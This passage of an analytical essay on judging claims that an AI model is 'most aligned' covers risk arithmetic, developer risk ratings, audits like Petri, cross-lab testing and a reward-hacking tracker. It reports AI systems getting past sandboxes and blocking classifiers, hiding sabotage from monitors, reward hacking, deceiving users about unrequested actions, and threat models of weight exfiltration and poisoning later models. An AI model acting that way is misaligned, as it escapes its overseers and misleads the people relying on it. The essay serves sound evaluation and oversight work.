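The misbehaviour rate falls by 60%, but total harm rises sixfold because the model does five times the work and each incident does three times the harm. The rate would have to fall by 93%, to a fifteenth of its old level, just to keep total harm at 100 units.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published alongside the Mythos Preview card, draws the same general conclusion. Anthropic would probably rate a much more capable model as riskier than Mythos Preview even if the two had similar propensities. The company therefore thinks that maintaining its current precautions isn't enough and that it has to improve them faster as models become more capable.

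For ordinary damage, harm per task is probably a better measure than total harm, since the new model also did five times as much work. It caused 1.2 units of harm per 10,000 tasks, compared with 1 unit for the old model, and a customer might gladly accept that increase in return for the extra work. Without the new model, people or other models would have done some of the additional 4 million tasks, and they make mistakes too. Total harm matters more when the harm is irreversible or falls on people who got none of the benefit.

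### Why an average hides the worst cases

The formula uses the average harm per incident, which an alignment score doesn't measure. A judge's scale stops at 10, but the damage from a failure can keep growing.

Suppose two models each go through 10,000 sessions, and every harmless session scores 1 for misaligned behaviour. Model X has 50 bad sessions, each of which scores 4 and costs someone $200. Model Y has only five. Four of them are like X's, and the fifth scores 10 and costs $1 million:

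| | Bad sessions | Average score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 50 | 1.0150 | $10,000 |
| Model Y | 5 | 1.0021 | $1,000,800 |

Lower scores are better, so Y has the clearly better score, even though its failures do 100 times as much harm. A worst-case score would reveal the problem, but only if the audit happened to include the session that went badly wrong.

Anthropic called Mythos Preview "exceptionally well aligned in its average-case behavior" but also reported rare, more serious failures, which good average behavior doesn't rule out.

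Greater capability can also make good scores less reassuring. In the April risk update, Anthropic was moderately confident that Mythos Preview wouldn't attempt any of the severe actions that most worried the company, but it had been more confident about earlier models with worse scores. Mythos Preview was better at some of the skills a model would need to hide bad intentions, so good results were weaker evidence that it had none. The jump in capability from Opus 4.6 was also unusually large, which made experience with older models a less reliable guide.

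This loss of confidence adds to expected harm. If the chance of an undetected serious fault rises from 1% to 2%, and such a fault would do the same damage in either model, the expected harm from these faults doubles, even if every score has improved.

### What do the risk ratings cover?

Anthropic's risk ratings cover much less than misbehaviour in general. The April rating covers the risk that a model, acting on its own inside an organisation that relies on it, makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic prioritises actions that would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by a large proportion, such as half.

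Anthropic examined six ways this could happen:

- doing poor work on safety research across the board
- sabotaging selected pieces of safety research
- planting weaknesses in code for later models to exploit
- corrupting the training data of later models
- copying a model's weights to an outside computer and running there
- setting up an unmonitored copy inside Anthropic

The "very low" rating leaves out honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people, and the analysis considers only use within Anthropic. A customer worried about deleted files therefore learns very little from the rating.

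Anthropic reached the rating by separately judging how likely the model was to attempt such an action and how likely an attempt was to succeed despite monitoring and security. Alignment tests mainly inform the first judgement. Success depends on the model's skill and the company's defences, and a more skilled model can make those defences less effective. For its most autonomous internal work, Anthropic uses either sandboxes or classifiers that block dangerous actions. It thought Mythos Preview could probably get past at least one of these, because the model had already got past earlier versions for harmless purposes.

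### How the ratings moved

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, rated the risk from the models that Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025 as very low, but not fully negligible. Anthropic used almost the same words for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Six months later, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported, the company raised its broad estimate from "very low" to "low". The whole sequence looks like this:

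| Date | Models concerned | Alignment result | Risk rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2025 | Models deployed by summer 2025 | Several models, no single result | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| Feb 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Comparable to Opus 4.5 | Very low, but not negligible |
| Apr 2026 | Mythos Preview | Best so far on essentially all measures | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| Jun 2026 | Sonnet 5 | Better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures, behind recent Opus and Mythos models | Very low, but higher than for previous Sonnet models |
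| Jul 2026 | Opus 5 | Best so far on the automated audit | Very low, but higher than before Mythos Preview |
| Aug 2026 | Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 | Mythos 5 slightly behind Mythos Preview | Low |

No rating in the sequence is lower than the one before it, although the alignment results went both up and down.

Anthropic rated Sonnet 5 as riskier than any earlier Sonnet model, despite its better alignment results. It still judged that Sonnet 5 added little to the company's overall risk, because other Claude models were more capable. In tests, Sonnet 5 almost never managed to carry out a forbidden side task without a monitor noticing.

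The risk rating didn't fall in July, even though Opus 5 had the best audit results of any Claude model. Anthropic was rating the risk from "our models" together, and releasing Opus 5 didn't take Mythos 5 out of use. The rating is also coarse, so one model could be half as risky as another and both could still be rated "very low".

The rise in August is harder to interpret because the report's scope also changed. According to a LessWrong post, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), the August report covers Mythos 5 and Model 2 as of 15 July, before the release of Opus 5, so it doesn't assess Opus 5. Model 2 is an experimental model, slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, that Anthropic uses internally and doesn't plan to release.

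According to the post, the August report also considers customers' use of the models and adds two ways a model could cause a catastrophe, by undermining research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments. A broader definition can only add risk, so April's "very low" and August's "low" aren't strictly comparable, just as scores from two different test suites aren't. But Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents as its reason for the higher risk rating, so the broader definition was probably not the main cause.

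In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic attributed its models' break-ins to a failure of operational security and to two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. Alignment tests might have detected the two alignment problems, but they don't measure whether someone has configured a network correctly. The LessWrong post says Anthropic also lost some confidence in one of its arguments after another company's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The estimated risk from Claude can therefore rise even if no Claude model has changed.

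The post also shows why better scores may have little effect on the risk rating. Anthropic considers its models likely to have the kinds of misbehaviour it already knows about, because it has seen examples. The rating stays low because Anthropic expects those faults to do little catastrophic harm, and expects to catch and contain them if they do. Halving the rate of reckless file deletion would be an improvement, but it would barely change the rating.

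### Best available, or good enough?

A model can rank first and still fall short of the standard a particular job requires. Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent to maintain its patient records and will accept no more than one unauthorised deletion in 100,000 tasks. If the three available models make one in 10,000, one in 25,000 and one in 40,000, the third is the best but still exceeds that limit. The hospital could reject all three, or require a person to approve every deletion, which might bring them all within the limit.

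Anthropic applied a threshold of this kind to Mythos Preview, its own best-aligned model. It urged the partners who received the model not to use it where reckless actions could do harm that is hard to reverse, even though it was less reckless than Opus 4.6. Claude Code has an automatic mode that blocks some dangerous actions, and Anthropic expected this to reduce the risk substantially but not to eliminate it.

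Showing that a model meets a risk limit takes stronger evidence than showing that it is safer than other models. If a judge overlooks half of every model's failures, the ranking stays the same, but a model that fails once in 60,000 jobs will appear to fail once in 120,000 and so meet the hospital's limit. The hospital would also need about 300,000 test jobs with no unauthorised deletions to be 95% confident that a model met the limit. Those jobs would have to resemble the hospital's own, because a test that is too easy can make every model look safe even if it ranks them correctly.

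OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra also seems to have depended on a threshold. In September 2026, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. That is a reason to withhold a model whether it did better or worse than GPT-6 Astra, which was already in use. OpenAI also doesn't seem to require each new model to beat the last, since in November it described GPT-6.2 Astra as much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. A requirement to stay within scope is useful to outsiders only if they know how often a model may fail and on what tasks. "Reliably" could mean 99% of the time, which allows 10,000 failures in a million tasks, or 99.999%, which allows 10.

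### When the comparison should decide

Comparative scores are most useful for choosing between models that would do the same job with the same permissions and supervision. When those conditions are the same, the more careful model is the better choice.

Suppose a company gives the same 1 million tasks to each of the two invented models from the first table. The old model causes 100 incidents and the new one causes 40, so the new model is safer unless its incidents are on average more than 2.5 times as harmful. In the table they were three times as harmful, which would make the new model slightly worse. But part of that extra harm presumably came from harder work and wider access. With the same tasks and permissions, the difference in harm per incident should be smaller, and the new model would probably be safer.

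The higher risk from Mythos Preview came from its abilities and wider use, and it misbehaves less often than Opus 4.6. A partner that replaced Opus 4.6 with Mythos Preview on existing jobs and kept the same checks could therefore reasonably expect fewer incidents.

The case for relying on alignment scores is strongest when the models are about equally capable. On Anthropic's index of general capability, which combines dozens of benchmarks, Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Mythos 5 scored 161.3, a difference well within the margin of error. Opus 5 was also worse at turning software flaws into attacks, producing 99 complete attacks to Mythos 5's 132 in a test based on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Opus 5 therefore had better alignment scores without a greater ability to do damage. It looks less risky than Mythos 5 for the same coding work under the same supervision, although Anthropic's monitoring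 of internal use didn't show a clear difference.

Developers face the same kind of choice when they compare two versions of a model that have similar abilities and would go to the same customers. Releasing the version that misbehaves less should reduce harm roughly in proportion. With Mythos 5, Anthropic chose a more usable version over one with slightly better alignment scores.

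## Can anyone outside the developer check the claim?

When a company calls a model its most aligned, it has usually designed the tests, run them, chosen which older models to put on the chart and published the result. This can bias the result even if everyone is honest. A team that has spent months on a model will probably look harder for mistakes when the score is bad than when it is good.

To check the claim, an outsider needs access to both the models and the tests, but often has only one. Anyone can pay to use Opus 5, but Anthropic's audit is private. Anthropic also has a public audit tool that is free to download, but most outsiders couldn't run it on Mythos Preview because only selected partners had access to that model.

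### Why Anthropic keeps its audit private

Anthropic's worry that published scenarios would leak into training data is reasonable. Developers train on text from the public web, and a filter that removes exact copies of a scenario may still let through a translation or a blog post about it. Anthropic would also have trouble publishing some of the material because the library it gives its investigator includes information on how the company uses Claude internally, and some sessions contain copies of the company's own code.

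Keeping the test private means that nobody else can repeat the audit. If 50 of the 1,150 scenarios are badly written, or the judge's instructions treat sensible caution as a fault, outsiders have little chance of noticing. Privacy also doesn't stop the developer from fitting its model to the test, because the developer can see the scores whenever it likes. Outsiders have to trust that it kept training and testing separate.

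The developer is probably right to keep current scenarios private, but it could publish retired ones or let an outside tester run the private suite. It could also let an outsider pick sessions at random and grade them by hand. If the outsider checks 100 sessions and finds no serious grading mistakes, the true rate of such mistakes is probably below about 3%. The outsider has to pick the sessions, because a developer could choose 100 that it already knows are fine.

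### Petri, the audit anyone can run

Anthropic released Petri in October 2025. It has the same basic design as the internal audit but uses a smaller, public set of scenarios. It simulates users and tools, and it works with models from many developers.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes the version released in January, which has 181 scenarios. Two investigators, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, each took every model through every scenario once, for 362 sessions per model. Three judges then scored each session, giving 1,086 sets of scores per model.

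Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the strongest results, which were about equal. Anthropic had called Opus 4.5 the most aligned frontier model two months earlier, before GPT-5.2 came out. A claim to lead the field can therefore go out of date within weeks, even on the developer's own tool. Grok 4 deceived users unusually often. It would do something nobody had asked for and then misdescribe it when questioned.

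For the Mythos Preview card in April, Anthropic used newer investigators (Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4) and newer judges, again one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It reported six measures:

- misaligned behaviour
- stated evaluation awareness
- cooperation with misuse
- deception of the user
- sycophancy
- encouragement of delusions

An early snapshot of Mythos Preview was "consistently at or near the front of the field" on the measures of safety and healthy engagement with users. That is a weaker result than ranking first on every measure, though the final model would probably have done better.

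Using judges from three companies limits favouritism. If Opus 4.6 scores Claude models half a point too favourably and the other two judges are unbiased, the average is off by only 0.17 points. If the developer publishes each judge's scores separately, a reader comparing a Claude model with a GPT model could also look at Gemini's scores alone. Using two investigators similarly helps if one is unusually good at provoking a particular company's models.

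But all three judges read the same sessions and apply the same definitions of bad behaviour, so adding judges can't correct for a definition that a rival developer would reject. The judges may also share blind spots, since their developers train them on similar text.

Extra judges don't make up for having few scenarios either. If the differences between two models varied as much as in our earlier example, the gap measured on 181 scenarios would have a margin of error of about 0.29, compared with 0.12 for the internal audit.

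The choice of scenarios may matter more than the choice of judges. Anthropic suggests testing draft scenarios on older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because they misbehave more readily. This is a sensible way to check whether a scenario works, but it could produce a set of scenarios that mostly covers faults Anthropic knows from its own models and has had time to fix. The set might miss faults found only in a rival's models.

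Making the tests more realistic can also change scores in unintended ways. Anthropic rewrote existing scenarios and added a filter for implausible messages, which together reduced Claude models' signs of evaluation awareness by a median of 47%. But several models also took less of the kind of initiative the test was designed to detect. After reading the sessions, Anthropic concluded that some models had probably missed the opportunities to misbehave, which now came later and were surrounded by dull material. Those models get the same good score as models that notice an opportunity and resist it.

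Outsiders can rerun Petri on any model they can use and see whether they get the same ranking. They couldn't do this for the April comparison without access to the early snapshot of Mythos Preview. Petri's first scenarios have also been online since October 2025, so newer models from any company may have been trained on them. Anthropic's private audit avoids this risk.

*Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Anthropic transferred development of Petri to an independent nonprofit that specialises in AI evaluation. Anthropic said it wanted people across the industry to see the results as neutral. Petri 3.0, released at the same time, has an optional add-on called Dish. Dish runs the audit with a model's real system prompt and the software that normally surrounds it, so the model has fewer clues that it is being tested.

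The transfer removes an obvious conflict of interest from the tool's future development. It doesn't make every Petri result independent, because whoever runs the tool still chooses the models, the settings and the results to publish. Readers still rely on Anthropic if it runs Petri on its own model and puts the chart in its system card.

### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other

Rival developers have a reason to look for faults in each other's models. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran some of their internal alignment tests on the other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's half of the exercise, which compared GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

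OpenAI's o3 often did as well as Anthropic's best models or better, though it refused more harmless requests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more likely to help with serious misuse, such as planning attacks or making drugs. Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree.

The result for o3 is the most convincing because it went against Anthropic's interest. A Claude model conducted the conversations and another graded them, so any favouritism would probably have hurt o3. The poor results for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are a little less convincing because favouritism could have contributed to them, although the judge usually couldn't see which model it was grading.

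Even then, an overall ranking was hard to state consistently. In their summary, Bowman and colleagues judge o3 and o4-mini to be at least as aligned overall as Anthropic's models. Later, they group o4-mini with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as worse on many measures, including misuse. The statements could both be true, depending on how the faults are weighted, but a reader who saw only the first would think better of o4-mini than one who saw only the second.

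Bowman and colleagues didn't intend a precise ranking. They used about 250 scenarios, which they called a "fairly arbitrary" set, and had no access to the models' private reasoning. They also had more experience with their own models, and their software couldn't run o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model. Anthropic also acknowledged that its set-up may have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage on tasks involving external tools, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*.

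OpenAI's half of the exercise found different weaknesses. According to The Decoder, Claude followed complex instructions well but was more prone to certain jailbreaks. In tests of whether models make up facts, it declined to answer up to 70% of the time. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that o3 and o4-mini answered more often but also made up more facts. Whether Claude did better on that test depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with no answer.

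Each company had relaxed some of its safety filters for the other. Techzine reports that Anthropic withdrew the special access soon afterwards in a dispute over terms of use, which both companies said had nothing to do with the tests. The results were also soon out of date. By the time the companies published them in late August, OpenAI had released GPT-5, which it said was substantially better on sycophancy and misuse. Neither company appears to have published a second exchange.

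### Gray Swan's tracker

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares models from many developers on 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, based on TechCrunch's reporting, gives a rate of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, the lowest of any model. The rate was 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

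Different models led on prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that a model reads. Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, at 2.3% and 2.5%, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. As in the comparisons of safety benchmarks, the ranking depends on which behaviour is tested.

The reward hacking results come from only 25 scenarios. iAfrica doesn't give the number of runs per scenario, but more runs would not make up for having so few scenarios. If the scenarios count equally, a model that cheats every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 scores 4%, so the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models could come from a single scenario. The high rates are harder to attribute to a few scenarios, because Grok 4.7 must have cheated at least sometimes in 13 or more, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 16 or more.

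The choice of tasks can change the rate greatly. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one collection of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another. On one task in the second collection, it eventually cheated in every run. METR suspected that o3 cheated more on the second collection partly because it could see exactly how those tasks were scored. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% rate therefore applies only to Gray Swan's scenarios, and the model could do far worse on others.

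The prompt injection figures need a similar qualification because they show the chance that at least one of 15 attacks succeeds. If each attack had the same independent chance of success, Gemini 4 Argon's 2.3% would rise to about 14% with 100 attacks, and Nemotron's 94.3% would correspond to about 17% for a single attack. A chart of single-attack rates would look much less alarming, even though the models' behavior was the same.

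Another outside study gives the tracker some support on reward hacking. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, published in May 2026 with its evaluation code, covers both coding and other tasks. Grok 4 had the highest rates of reward hacking in the study, and Claude models had the lowest. The models are older than those in Gray Swan's tracker, so the two studies can't confirm each other's exact order. But Grok models did badly and Claude models did well in both, which makes it less likely that either result is due only to the scenarios used.

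Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but it has business ties to the companies it ranks. According to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that Gray Swan developed 12 of the tracker's 17 tests with Nvidia. Gray Swan also sells software that blocks attacks, so it benefits commercially if people think unprotected models are vulnerable.

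The results don't suggest that clients can buy a good ranking. Google and xAI are clients, but their models did very badly on reward hacking. Nvidia helped develop the tests, but its model came last on prompt injection.

Clients may also get to practise for the test. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises tests that compare successive versions of a model before release. A developer that buys these tests can fix the weaknesses they reveal, and its model may then do especially well on the company's other tests but improve less against attackers who use other methods. The results don't show that this has happened, but Gray Swan could check by comparing clients with other developers on attacks it has never included in the tests it sells.

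### What outsiders can test before release

Many of the most useful outside tests take place before release, when the developer can still change or delay the model. At that stage, the developer decides who gets access, for how long and to which version. Help Net Security reports that UK AISI, METR and a group called Frontier Design tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before it came out.

An early snapshot can be better or worse than the final model, and the difference may vary from one trait to another. Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR got an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the released model. Testing a more capable version is a cautious way to look for dangerous abilities, because the released model can probably do less. It isn't necessarily a cautious way to test alignment, because the released model could still be more reckless.

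Time limits matter most for long tasks. Suppose a tester has access to a model for two weeks and each realistic task takes a day. Running ten tasks at once, the tester can finish 140. If the model behaves well in all of them, its true failure rate could still be about 2%, which would be far too high for an agent with access to important systems.

Outside testers also have to choose what to leave out. In the sabotage tests of Mythos Preview that the Anthropic card describes, the testers tried a limited number of scenarios and examined only one route to harm, undermining safety research. They found no unprompted sabotage, but warned that a model might sabotage research extremely rarely, or only when it was confident that nobody would notice. This result is too narrow to support the claim that outside testers found the model aligned.

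Anthropic let these testers read Mythos Preview's full reasoning, which is how they found that the model often hid what it was doing when it continued another model's sabotage. When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in 2025, it saw only their final answers. A tester with that level of access could have counted the sabotage but couldn't have compared it with the private reasoning.

After release, anyone can test a model for as long as they like, but usually with the developer's safeguards switched on and under its terms of use. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection to outside researchers, and that company policies often discouraged their work. Researchers who have to try to get a model to help with a crime may reasonably worry about losing their accounts. The brief recommends a safe harbour, meaning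 a promise not to punish good-faith research.

Even when outsiders test a model, they may not publish the results themselves. OpenAI says it regularly includes summaries of outside assessments in its system cards and supports testers who publish more detail. A summary in a developer's system card is useful, but readers need to know whether the testers wrote it and whether they could have published a critical report without the developer's permission.

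Even a fully independent test can't certify that a model is safe. UK AISI has written that the science is too young for that, though it considers outside evaluations important for verifying companies' claims. Confirming a ranking is easier but still requires enough information to tell whether the comparison was fair.

### What a report has to disclose

SecureBio, which assesses AI models for biological risks, publishes rules for its reports. It names the evaluations, surrounding software, tools and settings, and it discloses funding and other conflicts of interest. Developers see a report before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but SecureBio keeps control of the analysis and the writing.

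A report on alignment needs similar information, plus some that is specific to comparing models. Developers can provide nearly all of it without revealing current scenarios. For example, they can identify each scenario by a code number and list every model's score on it, so that outsiders can calculate the uncertainty.

| What to disclose | What outsiders can then check |
|---|---|
| The exact version of each model, and how any snapshot differs from the released one | Whether the result applies to the model people will use |
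| System prompts, tools, reasoning settings, safeguards and the number of attempts allowed | Whether the models faced the same conditions |
| The number of scenarios of each kind, how testers chose them, and which ones are anchors | Whether the selection favours one model, and whether scores are comparable with older ones |
| The investigators, the judges, their instructions and each judge's separate scores | Whether the ranking depends on one company's judge |
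| Every model and measure in the original plan, with reasons for leaving any out | Whether the developer reported only the flattering comparisons |
| Runs per scenario, unusable runs and the score differences on each scenario | Whether chance, or one or two scenarios, could explain the gap |
| How often the developer used the suite during training, and what it changed as a result | Whether the model may have been fitted to the test |
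| Signs of evaluation awareness in each model | Whether one model had more opportunity to behave well for the test |
| How long outside testers had access, what they could see and what they didn't test | How much a clean result rules out |
| Who paid, what other business the testers do with the developers, and who could edit or block the report | Whether anyone had a reason and an opportunity to influence the result |
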